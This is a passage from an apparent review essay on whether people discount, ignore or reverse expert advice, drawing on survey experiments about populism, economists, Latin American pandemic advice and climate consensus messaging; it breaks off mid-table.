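Listeners can infer bias from an expert's job as well as from her stated views. Hubner, Lerner and Shulman (2026), in *How the public evaluates various sources of scientific information*, found that people see public health experts and academic scientists, but not medical doctors, as more liberal. People also rated doctors the most credible and benevolent.

Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker (2026), in *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise*, measured how much an expert's known politics matter to laypeople. They first asked 208 Americans what they would look for in an expert, and most gave little importance to political preferences. Then 498 people read short biographies of invented experts that did not reveal the experts' views. Long research experience raised trust by 0.54 standard deviations, a relevant degree by 0.53 and recognition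 from other scientists by 0.41. An Ivy League degree raised it by only 0.11 and a large public following by 0.09. People seem to judge expertise quite sensibly when they know nothing about an expert's opinions.

In the third experiment, 1,776 people who supported or opposed abortion rights read a biography of the author of a best-selling book on abortion. The author had either a medical degree and long research experience, or a degree in mechanical engineering and much less experience. The biography either stated the author's position on abortion or left it out. Participants then rated their trust on a seven-point scale.

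When participants didn't know the author's position, the doctor scored 4.92 for trust and the engineer 3.98. An engineer who agreed with the participant scored 5.05, about the same as the doctor whose views were unknown. A doctor who disagreed scored 4.01, so learning of the disagreement lowered trust about as much as replacing the doctor with an engineer. Overall, the author's views had a larger effect than qualifications (0.195 against 0.075 on a measure of the share of variation in trust). Supporters and opponents of abortion rights were about equally biased.

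Participants might defend some of these judgments. An author's position on abortion is partly a moral one, and someone who thinks the evidence favours her side has reason to suspect that a researcher on the other side misread it. But participants also thought that an author who agreed with them had spent longer studying the subject and had a more relevant academic background, even though agreeing with someone doesn't make their engineering degree more relevant to abortion.

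These results all show discounting of trust. The disagreeing doctor scored 4.01, almost exactly the middle of the scale, so on average participants neither trusted nor distrusted the doctor. Güngör and colleagues did not ask whether participants thought the doctor was usually wrong, or measure whether anyone's beliefs about abortion changed, so the experiment could not have detected reversing.

Politics can affect whom people consult even when the question has nothing to do with politics. In an experiment by Joseph Marks and colleagues, participants sorting shapes preferred advice from people who shared their politics, even over people who were better at the task. In *Politics interferes with the ability to assess expertise* (2018), a news release about the experiment, Marks warns that this habit could leave people badly misinformed on questions that have a correct answer. When participants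 passed over a good adviser, they ignored her answers rather than choosing the opposite.

Peresman, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Populists Listen to Expertise?*, surveyed over 7,500 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Denmark and the Czech Republic about populism, the belief that a corrupt elite is set against ordinary people. Among the most populist quarter of respondents, 62% trusted scientists, compared with 87% of the least populist quarter. But the most populist quarter were only slightly more likely to think it acceptable for people to ignore what scientific experts say (18% against 14%).

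Each respondent then read four pieces of expert advice, on climate policy, immigration, treatment for a transgender child, and giving birth at home or in hospital. The researchers randomly varied which side the advice took, whether the argument was strong or weak, and whether a government body, an independent expert or nobody else backed it. Respondents said on a five-point scale how likely they were to accept the advice.

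The predicted gap between the least and most populist respondents was 0.44 points. A strong argument raised acceptance by 0.22 points compared with a weak one, and the effect was about the same for populists and everyone else. Backing from an independent expert added only 0.05 points, and backing from a government body added nothing. The gap varied widely between countries. It was significant on three of the four topics in the Netherlands but on none in Britain.

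The most populist respondents rated the advice as much more politically biased than the least populist did, by 0.95 points. In a statistical analysis, this perception accounted for about 97% of the link between populism and rejecting advice. However, respondents rated the bias after reading the advice, so some may have decided it was biased because they disliked it. Peresman and colleagues still found the link between populism and perceived bias after adjusting for people's existing opinions, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

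Populists seem to discount expert advice rather than believe the opposite. They accept less of it, but a better argument moves them towards the adviser's position, just as it moves other people. Someone determined to believe the opposite of what an expert says would have no reason to be persuaded by the expert's better arguments. However, Peresman and colleagues did not ask a comparison group about the same proposals without giving them any advice, so some respondents may have weighed the arguments and ignored the experts altogether.

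### When almost all economists disagree with you

People may distrust experts' competence rather than their motives. In *I know best*, Agranov, Elliott and Ortoleva (2024) tried to isolate this kind of distrust with a survey of 3,000 Americans in November 2020. Participants predicted whether unemployment would rise or fall that month, and whether inflation would be higher or lower than the month before. A correct prediction could earn them $10. The researchers then asked whether participants would want to change their answer if at least 90% of a group of economists at institutions such as the Federal Reserve and the World Bank had made the opposite prediction. The economists would be predicting for themselves, not giving advice, so they would have no reason to mislead anyone.

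Only 24% of participants would switch to the economists' answer on unemployment, and 34% on inflation. The figures were 21% and 28% for the answer of a majority of 60% or more, and 14% to 16% for the answer of other survey participants of a similar age.

The remaining 76% on unemployment kept their own answer. The question had two possible answers and only applied if the economists disagreed with the respondent, so these people were already on the opposite side and could only stay or switch. The 76% could therefore include people who gave the economists' view less weight, ignored it, or took it as evidence for the opposite.

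Suppose a participant is 75% sure that unemployment will rise, which was the median level of confidence. She should switch her answer only if she thinks the economists are more than three times as likely to disagree with her when she is wrong as when she is right. If she thinks they are twice as likely, her confidence falls from 75% to 60%. She keeps her answer, so she appears to have ignored the economists even though they made her much less confident.

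This explanation does not work for people who were initially unsure. Someone who is 55% sure should switch even if the economists are only slightly informative. Yet among participants with below-median confidence, only 30% switched on unemployment and 41% on inflation when 90% of economists disagreed with them, and the shares were similar among the least confident. Most of these people seem to have thought that the economists knew almost nothing, or else disliked changing an answer they had already given. Agranov and colleagues favour the first reading, which would mean that these participants ignored the economists.

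Agranov and colleagues never asked people whether they would want to change their prediction if economists agreed with it. Only that question could have identified people who believe the opposite of what economists say, since they would take the agreement as a sign that they were wrong. The 24% is therefore strong evidence that few people follow economists against their own opinion, but no evidence that anybody takes the opposite view from them.

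Of young Democrats with degrees, 40% would follow the economists on unemployment, compared with 12% of older Republicans without degrees. These older Republicans were no more willing to follow economists than to follow other people their own age. Since the researchers had removed the economists' financial motive, these participants may have doubted economists' skill or suspected that politics affects even economists' private forecasts. Participants' politics affected their own forecasts, as Republicans were more likely to predict that unemployment would fall under a Republican president.

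### Choosing advisers who agree

In *'Identify the Expert'*, Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues (2023) set up an experiment in which judging advisers by how often they agree with one's own answers leads people to the wrong one. They asked 600 people in England and Wales ten economics questions, each with two possible answers. After answering each one, participants saw the answers of two computerised advisers. "The Expert" always gave the answer that academic economists agreed on. "The Populist" gave the answer that had been most popular with the public in a pilot study, and was right on only four questions. Participants knew how each adviser worked but not which was which. They then chose one to answer all ten questions for them, and earned £3.15 if it was the Expert and £1.05 if it was the Populist.

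The researchers divided participants into three groups of 200, who saw different information before they chose:

| What participants saw, besides the advisers' answers | Chose the Expert | Chose the Expert when the Populist agreed more with the answers shown |
|---|---|---|
| Their own answers | 32.5% | 17.2% |
| Their own answers and how many were right | 42% | 38.9% |
| Another person's answers and how many were right | 34% | 33.3% |

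Most participants picked whichever adviser agreed more often with the answers in front of them, including about 85% of the first group. Participants in all three groups did worse than they would have by tossing a coin.

Alysandratos and colleagues argue that choosing an adviser who agrees with you is a good idea only if you already know the subject. People who know little about a technical and counterintuitive subject should often choose the adviser they disagree with. This is because the two advisers differed only on the six of ten questions where the popular answer was wrong. A participant who got one of these six right agreed with the Expert, and otherwise with the Populist. Participants in the first group got only about 36% of them right, so on average they agreed with the Populist on more of the ten questions (6.9) than with the Expert (5.2).

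Suppose Ruth sides with adviser A on four of the disputed questions and with adviser B on two. If she knows that people like her are right on such questions 36% of the time, the chance that A is the Expert is

$$\frac{0.36^4\times 0.64^2}{0.36^4\times 0.64^2+0.36^2\times 0.64^4}\approx 24\%$$

so she should choose B. But if she thinks she is right 70% of the time, the same formula gives A an 84% chance of being the Expert. Participants were overconfident in just this way, since their average confidence was 70% or more on each of the six questions. When the researchers calculated whom each person in the first group should choose given his or her stated confidence, 69% had chosen accordingly. Most people in this group were therefore reasoning fairly well from a mistaken view of their own knowledge.

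Overconfidence is a weaker explanation for the second group's mistakes, because these participants learned their scores. The Expert was always right, so he agreed with each participant exactly as often as she was right. A participant who scored five could therefore look for the adviser who agreed with her five times, without knowing any economics. Yet of the participants for whom this method gave a clear answer, only 45.6% chose the Expert. Judging someone else's answers did not help either, so pride in their own answers was probably not the main obstacle. Most people didn't find the method, much as Naborn and colleagues' participants did not think of betting against a bad forecaster.

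These participants followed a worse adviser and so ignored a better one, the Expert. They did not believe the opposite of what he said, and they did not distrust him as an expert, because they did not know who he was. If Ruth chose an adviser she disagreed with, she would be treating her own opinions on the disputed questions as a sign of what is false and then following the Expert, so she would not be believing the opposite of what an expert says either.

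The argument is harder to apply in ordinary life, because participants knew that one adviser was always right and knew exactly how the other chose his answers. Outside the experiment, a crank can disagree with Ruth as often as an economist does, so she needs other evidence, such as an adviser's training, to tell which one is the expert.

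## Experiments in which an expert's endorsement lowers agreement

Some survey experiments come closer than those on biased experts to testing whether people move away from an expert's view. Researchers give everyone the same advice or claim but tell only some people that experts support it. If those people agree less than the others, naming the experts has caused a backlash. The strongest evidence of backlash comes from Latin America during the COVID-19 pandemic, where people agreed less with advice to avoid gatherings when told that experts supported it. However, naming experts did not lower agreement with general health advice, and several other large experiments have found no backlash.

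### Pandemic advice in Latin America

Albornoz, Bottan and colleagues (2024), in *Backlash against expert recommendations*, surveyed about 26,700 people in 12 countries between October 2020 and February 2021. Each person read three of four pieces of health advice and said how far they agreed with each. Two of the four were new with the pandemic (avoid social gatherings, and wear a facemask even outdoors) and two were familiar (exercise regularly, and spend time outdoors to get vitamin D). For most people the advice began "experts recommend", and the researchers randomly described the experts as working in government, in the private sector or at universities, or did not say where they worked. A control group read the same advice with no mention of experts, for example "it is important to exercise regularly".

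| Advice | Agreed when no expert was named | Change in agreement when experts were named | Change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid social gatherings | 88.4% | −4.4 points | +1.1 points |
| Wear a facemask | 80.4% | −1.4 points | +1.8 points |
| Spend time outdoors | 85.2% | +0.5 points | −0.2 points |
| Exercise regularly | 82.8% | +0.6 points | +0.3 points |

The changes for the two familiar pieces of advice are too small to distinguish from zero. The drop for gatherings is nearly nine times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Albornoz and colleagues repeated the experiment in December 2021 with about 9,000 people in seven of the countries, who looked back on the advice they had heard during the pandemic. Naming experts again lowered agreement with avoiding gatherings, by 4.4 points. It also lowered agreement with masks by 7.2 points and raised agreement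 with exercise by 5 points.

Most of those who stopped agreeing became neutral. For every 44 people who no longer agreed that they should avoid gatherings, 11 more disagreed and 33 more were neutral. About 84% of people still agreed with the advice when experts were named.

The experiment also does not show what people would have thought without any advice, because the control group read the advice too. Simply stating that something is important may persuade people a little. Suppose 85% of people would favour avoiding gatherings if they had read no advice, 88% favour it after reading that it is important, and 84% after reading that experts recommend it. Three of the four points lost would then come from people ignoring the advice once they knew its source, and only one from support falling below where it stood without advice. The same problem arose with the cough remedy recommended by a drug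 addict. The Latin American result is therefore firm evidence that naming experts can make advice less popular, but weaker evidence that people took the experts' word as a sign that the opposite was true.

People's plans for the following week did not always match their opinions. Naming experts lowered agreement with wearing a mask, but it raised the share who planned to wear one consistently by 1.7 points. It also raised the share who planned to spend time outdoors on at least three days by 2.3 points, and lowered the share who planned to attend no gatherings by 1.7 points, from 62% in the control group. People who had concluded from the experts' advice that masks were useless would be unlikely to plan to wear them more often, so some of the lost agreement may reflect irritation with experts rather than a changed belief about masks. These effects are small, though, and they concern intentions,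 not behavior.

### Results by level of trust

In the December 2021 survey, Albornoz and colleagues first asked people how much they had trusted experts before the pandemic. About half said that they had distrusted experts or felt indifferent about them. The effect of naming experts differed between the two halves:

| Advice | Effect on people who trusted experts | Effect on people who distrusted them or were indifferent |
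|---|---|---|
| Avoid social gatherings | −2.0 points | −6.6 points |
| Wear a facemask | −4.9 points | −9.2 points |
| Spend time outdoors | +3.9 points | No clear effect |
| Exercise regularly | +8.2 points | No clear effect |

On exercise and time outdoors, people who trusted experts followed them and the distrustful half ignored them. If the distrustful half had thought experts were wrong more often than chance about health in general, naming experts should have lowered their agreement about exercise too.

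On gatherings and masks, both halves agreed less with the advice when they heard that it came from experts, and the distrustful half's agreement fell further. Distrust therefore made the backlash worse, but it can't be the whole cause, since people who said they trusted experts showed the backlash too. People answered the trust question just before reading the advice, so those who had just reported distrusting experts may have felt obliged to disagree with them. This is less of a worry for the overall result than for the gap between the two halves, because the earlier surveys found a backlash without asking about trust first.

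### People who mistrust experts in general

Political scientists call a general mistrust of experts and intellectuals anti-intellectualism. Merkley (2020), in *Anti-Intellectualism, Populism, and Motivated Resistance to Expert Consensus*, measured it by asking Americans how much they trusted groups of experts such as doctors and economists. In both the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US adults, and a new survey of about 3,600 people from Mechanical Turk, people who trusted experts less were more likely to reject scientists' positions on climate change, nuclear power, genetically modified food and adding fluoride to water. The link was stronger among people interested in politics.

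A link between distrusting experts and disagreeing with them does not show how people respond to experts, because people may distrust scientists who contradict what they already believe. Merkley therefore also ran an experiment in which some people learned that experts agreed on an issue. Those who scored high in anti-intellectualism became more opposed to the experts' position.

If that result is right, it is close to reversal, and Merkley's measure suits the question better than most because it is about experts in general, not one disputed subject. But he described the experiment more cautiously in his doctoral thesis, *When experts talk, does anyone listen?* (2019), writing that anti-intellectuals are "less persuaded" by messages of expert agreement, particularly after they have seen anti-elite rhetoric. In an article for Good Authority, a political science website, he also wrote that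 such people are unlikely to be persuaded by expert consensus because they do not trust experts. Both descriptions mean that these people discount or ignore experts, not that they become more opposed to what experts say.

Fitting a straight line to the data can make it look as though mistrustful people move away from the experts when they only ignore them. Suppose people score from 0 to 10 on mistrust, with equal numbers at each score. A message raises agreement by 8 points among people who score 0, and its effect shrinks steadily to nothing at a score of 7 and stays there. A straight line fitted to these effects keeps sloping downwards, so at a score of 10 it shows the message lowering agreement by about 1.5 points, even though the message had no effect on people with that score. To rule this out, a researcher has to look at the most mistrustful people separately.

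A later study found that mistrustful people's behavior was closer to ignoring experts than to believing the opposite of what they say. Merkley and Peter Loewen ran two experiments with about 2,500 Canadians, which the University of Toronto's Munk School describes in *Anti-intellectualism and the mass public's response to the COVID-19 pandemic*. Participants chose between sources of COVID-19 news and information whose features the researchers varied. People generally preferred information from experts, but this preference faded among those with high anti-intellectualism. People who believe the opposite of what experts say would still have had a reason to seek out expert information, because it would tell them what to reject.

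The economist Michael Weber, with Luigi Guiso and Sebastian Link, asked Europeans about subjects such as immigration, competition with China and the retirement age, then told them what a panel of leading economists thought. In early results described in 2020 by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, people interested in economics or public policy tended to move towards the economists' views. People who lacked these interests, or had said they distrusted academic expertise, moved in the opposite direction.

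Distrust of academics might explain why some of these people moved away, but a lack of interest in economics is no reason to think that economists are usually wrong. Weber also gave only the direction of the shift, and he and his colleagues were still analysing the responses. The result is a reason to look for the same pattern elsewhere, but it doesn't show much more. In an earlier study, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales told Americans what economists thought, and the participants kept their own opinions, according to Chicago Booth.

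Sapienza and Zingales suggest that people and economists often answer different questions. An economist who says that a trade agreement benefited Americans may assume that the government compensated those who lost their jobs. Someone who doesn't trust the government to do that can believe the economist is competent and honest but still ignore the verdict and think the agreement did harm.

### Four explanations for a backlash

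One explanation is that people are reversing what the experts say. If so, the source should matter. Governments imposed restrictions on gatherings, so a government expert had a reason to defend them. Many private businesses lost customers because of the restrictions, so a private-sector expert who recommended avoiding gatherings was arguing against her own side's interests. Her advice, like that of the former industry man who argued for protecting the river, should have been more persuasive.

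Albornoz and colleagues found that agreement with avoiding gatherings fell by similar amounts when the advice came from government experts (4.7 points), private-sector experts (5.2) or academics (5.1). It fell by less, 2.6 points, when the advice came from unspecified "experts". People do not seem to have considered who was speaking and what the speaker stood to gain, at least not in the way that Bayes' rule requires. They may have seen all experts as supporters of the restrictions, but that would be a reason to ignore experts on gatherings, not to believe the opposite.

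A second explanation is group identity. People may reject a view because a group they oppose holds it. The political scientist Stephen Nicholson tested this with party leaders in survey experiments around the 2008 US presidential election. When Americans learned that the other party's candidate supported a policy, they moved away from it, but they hardly moved towards a policy their own candidate supported.

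It can be sensible to move away from an opposing politician's position, just as it can be sensible to vote against a friend who disagrees with you on most ballot measures. But that reasoning does not extend to factual claims, such as an expert's statement that masks reduce infection. Nicholson's result therefore shows that endorsements can repel people, not that people come to believe the opposite of a factual claim. It would carry over to experts only if people saw them as belonging to a rival political group.

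The Latin American experiment did not link the experts to any party, so it cannot directly test the role of group identity. Group identity could still explain why only pandemic advice produced a backlash, if masks and gatherings had become political symbols but exercise had not. Researchers could test this by telling some people that the experts belong to their own party and seeing whether the backlash disappears.

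A third possibility is reactance, in which people resist a threat to their freedom. Governments had made laws about gatherings and masks but not about exercise, so advice on gatherings and masks could feel like an order. Albornoz and colleagues used personality questions about obeying rules and accepting change as a stand-in for reactance. People who scored as disobedient or closed to change were about 12 points less likely to agree with the pandemic advice, whether or not an expert gave it. But the researchers could not show that naming experts lowered agreement more among these people than among others.

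This test is weak, and its results leave reactance possible. Among disobedient people, the estimated backlash was larger by 1.5 points for gatherings and 3.3 points for masks, which is almost half as much again as among obedient people. The estimates were too uncertain to distinguish no difference from a substantial one. A questionnaire designed to measure reactance, such as the Hong Psychological Reactance Scale, would have made a better test.

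The researchers also checked whether people were reacting to pressure from friends and family. About 40% of people reported strong pressure to keep their distance or wear a mask, compared with 10% for exercise. But naming experts had the same effect on people who felt strong pressure as on everyone else. The backlash also did not differ between people who often gave money or time to others and people who rarely did.

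The fourth explanation is anger at restrictions. Albornoz and colleagues divided the countries by how strict their governments' rules were in February 2021. In the five strictest (Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Panama and Peru), naming experts lowered agreement with avoiding gatherings by 6.1 points, compared with 2.9 points in the other seven. For masks, the drops were 2.4 and 0.5 points, though the difference between them could be due to chance.

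Other differences between countries could be responsible, because strict rules were not randomly assigned. Two of the strict countries, Argentina and Peru, took part only in the earlier of the two combined surveys. The drop for gatherings was 7.8 points in that survey and 2.2 in the later one, so some of the apparent effect of strict rules may come from when and how the researchers surveyed people. Naming experts also lowered agreement with advice to spend time outdoors by 0.9 points in the strict countries, but raised it by 1.7 points in the others. If anger at restrictions was the cause, it seems to have also affected how people responded to advice unrelated to those restrictions.

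The best account of these results is that general distrust removes most of the persuasive effect experts would otherwise have, so people ignore them. On this account, something connected with the restrictions then lowers agreement among trusting and distrustful people alike. Anger and reactance fit this drop better than an inference about experts' accuracy does, because people who thought experts were accurate also agreed less. Anger and reactance also help explain how people could agree less with wearing masks and still plan to wear them.

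### Experiments that found no backlash

Guess and Coppock looked for backlash where it should in theory be strongest, among people who already opposed the message. Besides their gun-control experiment, they ran one on the minimum wage with 1,170 people recruited on Mechanical Turk. Each person watched two videos. Robert Reich, a former US labor secretary, presented one of the videos in favour of a higher minimum wage, and an economics professor presented one of those against it.

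Compared with people who saw one video from each side, opponents of a higher minimum wage who saw two videos in favour wanted a minimum about 60 cents an hour higher, and supporters who saw two videos against it wanted a minimum about $1.70 an hour lower. Both groups moved towards the views of speakers they had reason to dislike.

The third experiment repeated Lord, Ross and Lepper's death-penalty study, with additions. The researchers recruited 683 people with clear views on the death penalty and gave each two research reports. People who read two reports that the death penalty deters crime rated their belief in deterrence about one point higher, on a seven-point scale, than people who read two reports that it increases crime. This was true of both supporters and opponents of the death penalty.

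Across the three experiments, Guess and Coppock made 24 estimates of how a message affected a group, and in 23 of them the group moved in the direction of the message. The exception was supporters of gun control who saw evidence against it. Their support for a set of gun policies rose by 0.04 on an index, with a standard error of 0.06, so the change is not distinguishable from zero. If messages were as likely to repel people as to persuade them, 23 or more of 24 estimates would go in the direction of the message less than twice in a million tries. That figure treats the estimates as independent, which they aren't, because some come from the same people answering two questions, but the pattern is still very unlikely to be luck.

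Guess and Coppock also checked whether the averages might hide people whom the messages repelled. If a message persuades some people and repels others, the standard deviation of the answers should grow. It did not grow in the gun-control experiment or, once they allowed for the number of tests, in the death-penalty experiment. In the minimum-wage experiment, it grew in one of the groups that watched a video from each side, but they point out that this could also happen if the videos persuaded some people more than others.

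These results are compatible with the Latin American ones. Guess and Coppock's messages gave people evidence and arguments, while "experts recommend avoiding gatherings" tells them little more than what experts think. A person who dislikes experts can still learn something from a graph of crime rates, but not from an endorsement alone. Guess and Coppock also distinguish their findings from research on party endorsements, which sometimes move people in opposite directions.

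The five-country experiment on populism offers a closer comparison, because Peresman and colleagues randomly added an expert source to some of the advice. They expected the source to help less among populists. The estimates leaned that way but were not statistically distinguishable from zero, and they found no significant backlash. They are sceptical of this result because the added source hardly affected anybody. The advice already came from an expert, so a second one may have made little difference.

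According to Peresman and colleagues, Daniel Bergan and colleagues (2022) found that when experts agreed, their message could persuade even populists who strongly distrusted experts. This conflicts with Merkley's finding about mistrustful Americans, who had also heard that experts agreed. Differences in the issues or in how the researchers measured mistrust might explain the conflict. The kind of expert may matter too. Albornoz and colleagues cite a 12-country study by Yann Algan and others in which people were more willing to comply with pandemic advice from Nobel laureates than with the same advice from governments. No group in that study read the advice without a source, so it could not show whether either source made people less willing to comply.

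### How small groups and chance can look like backlash

Researchers who look for backlash usually look in subgroups, such as the most distrustful people or the strongest partisans. The smaller the group, the more its average varies by chance. Suppose researchers survey 3,600 people and tell half of them that experts agree on a yes-or-no question on which public opinion is evenly divided. If they look only at the most distrustful tenth, they are comparing about 180 people with another 180, and the standard error of the difference is about 5.3 percentage points.

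With so much noise, a message that raises this group's agreement by 3 points will appear to lower it 28% of the time. These apparent drops will usually not be statistically significant, because that requires a drop of more than about 10 points. But the same threshold means that if a message lowers agreement by 4 points, about as much as in Latin America, the survey has only a 12% chance of detecting the backlash. When a survey does detect it, the estimated drop will be at least 10 points, more than twice the true size.

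Checking many subgroups makes false alarms likely. If a message has no effect on anyone and researchers check 20 separate groups, they have a 40% chance of finding at least one significant drop. If they publish only that group's result, readers will see only a backlash. Guess and Coppock, and Peresman and colleagues, guarded against this by registering their main hypotheses before collecting data, though Guess and Coppock did so for only two of their three experiments.

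In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that correcting a false claim, for instance about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, made some people believe it more. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later ran 36 versions of the experiment on different issues and found such an effect in only one, according to Guess and Coppock. Chance would produce about one significant backfire in 36 if corrections had no effect. But in a separate study, Nyhan and others found that correcting a myth about vaccines made people who were wary of vaccines less willing to vaccinate, and a second experiment found the same.

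Sometimes agreement falls because people are following the experts. *Surveys on the Existence of Extraterrestrial Intelligent Life and Effects of Revealing Expert Consensus* (2025) describes an experiment in which people learned that 58% of experts agreed that intelligent life exists elsewhere in the universe. Among the 5,106 participants who remembered the figure correctly, the share who thought such life definitely exists then fell from 60.5% to 55.7%, and the share who thought it probably exists rose from 34.3% to 39.1%.

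After hearing that most experts (58%) agreed with them, participants became slightly less convinced, which moved them towards the experts' view. About 95% of participants already believed in such life, so they were more convinced than the experts, and learning this gave them a reason to be less sure. The experiment had no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from asking the same question twice.

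The Latin American backlash on gatherings passes most of these tests, because it appeared in the whole sample, in both of the first two surveys and again a year later. The evidence that people who generally mistrust experts disbelieve claims because experts agree on them is weaker, because it depends on the responses of a smaller group at one end of a scale. A survey could settle the question by recruiting several thousand highly mistrustful people, telling some that experts support a claim, telling others that experts reject it, and giving the rest no message before asking everyone for their views.

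## Climate change and the message that scientists agree

A consensus message tells people what share of experts agree on something, for example that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Researchers have tested such messages far more often on climate change than on vaccines or genetically modified food. The experiments usually compare people who read the message with people who read nothing or something unrelated, so they can detect a backlash. On average the message moves people slightly closer to the scientists' view, and conservatives are not a clear exception. In the best-known experiment with a contrary result, strongly pro-market Americans who read the message accepted human-caused warming less than similar people who had not read it.

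### What scientists agree on, and what people think of them

The 97% figure comes mainly from a study of research papers, which John Cook describes in *Closing the “consensus gap” by communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Cook, 2016), a doctoral thesis made up largely of published articles. Cook and eight colleagues read the abstracts of 11,944 climate papers published from 1991 to 2011. Of the 4,014 that took a position on whether humans are causing global warming, 97.1% agreed that they are. The researchers also asked authors to rate their own papers. Of the 1,381 papers rated as taking a position, 97.2% agreed.

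Richard Tol objected that the true figure is much lower, because two thirds of the abstracts took no position. Counting these as rejecting the claim brings agreement below 35%. Cook and other researchers who had done such studies replied that scientists stop restating a theory once nearly everyone accepts it, so by Tol's method geologists would not agree on plate tectonics either. Surveys of scientists found between 90% and 100% agreement among climate experts, depending on the question, the date and the sample. Agreement tends to be higher among scientists who know more about the climate. In one survey, 82% of Earth scientists thought human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures, compared with 97% of those actively publishing climate research.

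The public underestimates this agreement. Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from and about scientists*, surveyed 2,545 Americans. On average, respondents thought 78% of climate scientists agreed, and only 12% of respondents put the figure at 95% or more.

People who know that scientists agree may still doubt their motives. Orchinik and colleagues asked participants how biased and how skilled they thought climate scientists were. Republicans tended to find the scientists who doubt climate change credible, while Democrats tended to do the opposite. In the Australian and American samples that Cook describes, people with stronger support for free markets trusted climate scientists less and thought them less expert.

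*The Effect of Trust in Science and Media Use on Public Belief* (2023) pooled 13 studies and found that people who trust science more are more likely to accept that humans are changing the climate. But people may distrust scientists because they already doubt this. And someone who thinks climate scientists are biased has a reason to ignore what they say, but not to believe the opposite.

### The experiment in Australia and the United States

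In 2013 Cook and the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky surveyed 325 Americans and 400 Australians online. They randomly chose some people to read a short illustrated text explaining that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. They also randomly chose some to read a quotation about climate change from a highly qualified climate scientist, next to a photograph. All participants answered questions about the climate, climate scientists, and their support for unregulated markets, which the researchers used to measure political outlook.

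With the consensus message, participants estimated that 91% of climate scientists agreed that humans are causing warming, compared with 57% without it. Participants' own acceptance of human-caused warming rose much less. The message explained about 1% of the variation in acceptance, while support for free markets explained about 26%. The quotation from a single scientist also raised acceptance a little, and its effect did not vary detectably with people's outlook.

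In Australia, the consensus message increased acceptance of human-caused warming most among strong supporters of free markets, which narrowed the gap between them and everyone else. In the United States it widened the gap. Americans who were sceptical of free markets accepted human-caused warming more after reading the message, while the strongest supporters of free markets accepted it less than similar people who had not read it. Those supporters also trusted climate scientists less, whereas the message did not change Australians' trust.

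The drop among pro-market Americans is a backlash, but the evidence for it comes from few people. If about 160 Americans saw the consensus message and 160 did not, the most pro-market tenth is about 16 people in each group. The difference between two groups that small has a standard error of about 0.35 standard deviations, several times the typical effect of a consensus message.

The researchers estimated the effect at the extreme by fitting straight lines to everyone's answers, which may have produced a false drop there. The contrast between the two countries was also of borderline statistical significance. If the message had the same effect in both countries, chance would produce a contrast this large about 6% of the time for acceptance of human-caused warming, and about 4% of the time for the share of long-term climate trends that people blamed on human activity.

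The researchers also kept only participants who passed an attention check on the material. If people who disliked the message read it less carefully, the check would have excluded more of them from the group that saw it, making the two groups less comparable. Cook and Lewandowsky acknowledged that their effects were small and that they could not explain why the countries differed. They also noted that an earlier American experiment, with a shorter message and a pie chart, had moved conservatives more than liberals.

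### What distrustful people would have to assume

Cook and Lewandowsky then worked out what people would have to assume for these answers to follow from Bayes' rule. They used a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which beliefs affect which others, with probabilities attached to each arrow. In their network, a person's support for free markets affects both how likely they think human-caused warming is and how much they trust climate scientists. Those two beliefs then determine how likely they think it is that scientists would agree. They estimated eight probabilities, using the answers of people who had not read the message to represent beliefs before reading it and the answers of those who had to represent beliefs afterwards.

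Four of the eight give the estimated chance that scientists would agree that humans are causing warming:

| Does the person trust climate scientists? | Are humans causing warming? | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 77% | 98% |
| Yes | No | 1% | 0% |
| No | Yes | 4% | 94% |
| No | No | 84% | 48% |

The other four describe how outlook affects belief and trust. According to these, an American at the pro-market extreme starts out thinking there is an 18% chance that humans are causing warming and a 28% chance that climate scientists deserve trust. Under Bayes' rule, learning that the scientists agree should lower the 18% to 8%. The likelihood ratio is about 0.4, so this person should treat the scientists' agreement as evidence against human-caused warming. An Australian at the same extreme starts with a 5% belief in human-caused warming, which should rise to 16%.

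Cook and Lewandowsky attribute the American drop to the 84%, which they read as an expectation that scientists would manufacture a consensus even if humans were not warming the planet. But that expectation alone would not make belief fall. Someone who thinks scientists would fake agreement whether or not humans are warming the planet should give 84% in both of the last two rows. If the 4% became 84%, the American's belief would rise from 18% to 22%, because the scientists might be honest after all.

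The drop therefore depends on the 4%. Taken literally, the estimates mean that distrustful Americans think climate scientists would almost never agree that humans cause warming if it were true, and would usually agree on it if it were false. This would make the scientists anti-experts in their eyes, which is a much stranger suspicion than groupthink or greed. Cook and Lewandowsky expected the probability estimated at 4% to matter little, since few people distrust climate scientists and still accept human-caused warming. For the same reason, their experiment gave them little information to estimate it.

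So the network shows that a Bayesian reasoner could have changed their beliefs as the pro-market Americans did, but it does not show that these Americans reasoned this way. Nobody asked them how often they thought scientists would agree on something false. If they had given lower ratings just because the message irritated them, the fitting procedure would still have assigned them whatever suspicions best matched their answers. Cook and Lewandowsky leave open whether it is rational to expect a manufactured consensus.

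### Raising agreement from 50% to 99%

Orchinik and colleagues asked people to imagine that a survey had found that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans are causing climate change, and to rate their own belief in it from 0 to 100 at each level. People who believe the opposite of what scientists say should believe less as agreement rises, so this design can identify them better than comparing a single message with no message.

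On average, people's beliefs moved toward the scientists' view. Among the 847 participants who received no other information, belief rose by 0.24 points for each extra percentage point of agreement among scientists, or about 12 points between 50% and 99% agreement. The pattern was similar for Democrats, Republicans and independents. In a second sample of 521 people, belief rose by 0.46 points for each extra percentage point.

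However, the researchers estimated that belief fell as agreement rose for 26% of the 847 participants. Between 97% and 99% agreement, 54% lowered their belief. This doesn't show that half of Americans react against scientists who agree too much, because 42% also lowered their belief between 50% and 75%, where nobody has reason to suspect that agreement is too good to be true.

Much of this may be noise. People who place their belief on a 100-point scale five times in a row will not be perfectly consistent. Suppose that nobody is a reverser and that everyone's belief truly rises by 0.24 points for each point of agreement, but that each answer also varies at random with a standard deviation of 13 points. This would be enough for 26% of people to report a lower belief at 99% agreement than at 50%, and in fact about a quarter did. The same assumption predicts how many people should lower their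 belief at each step:

| Rise in agreement | Would lower their belief by chance alone | Did lower their belief |
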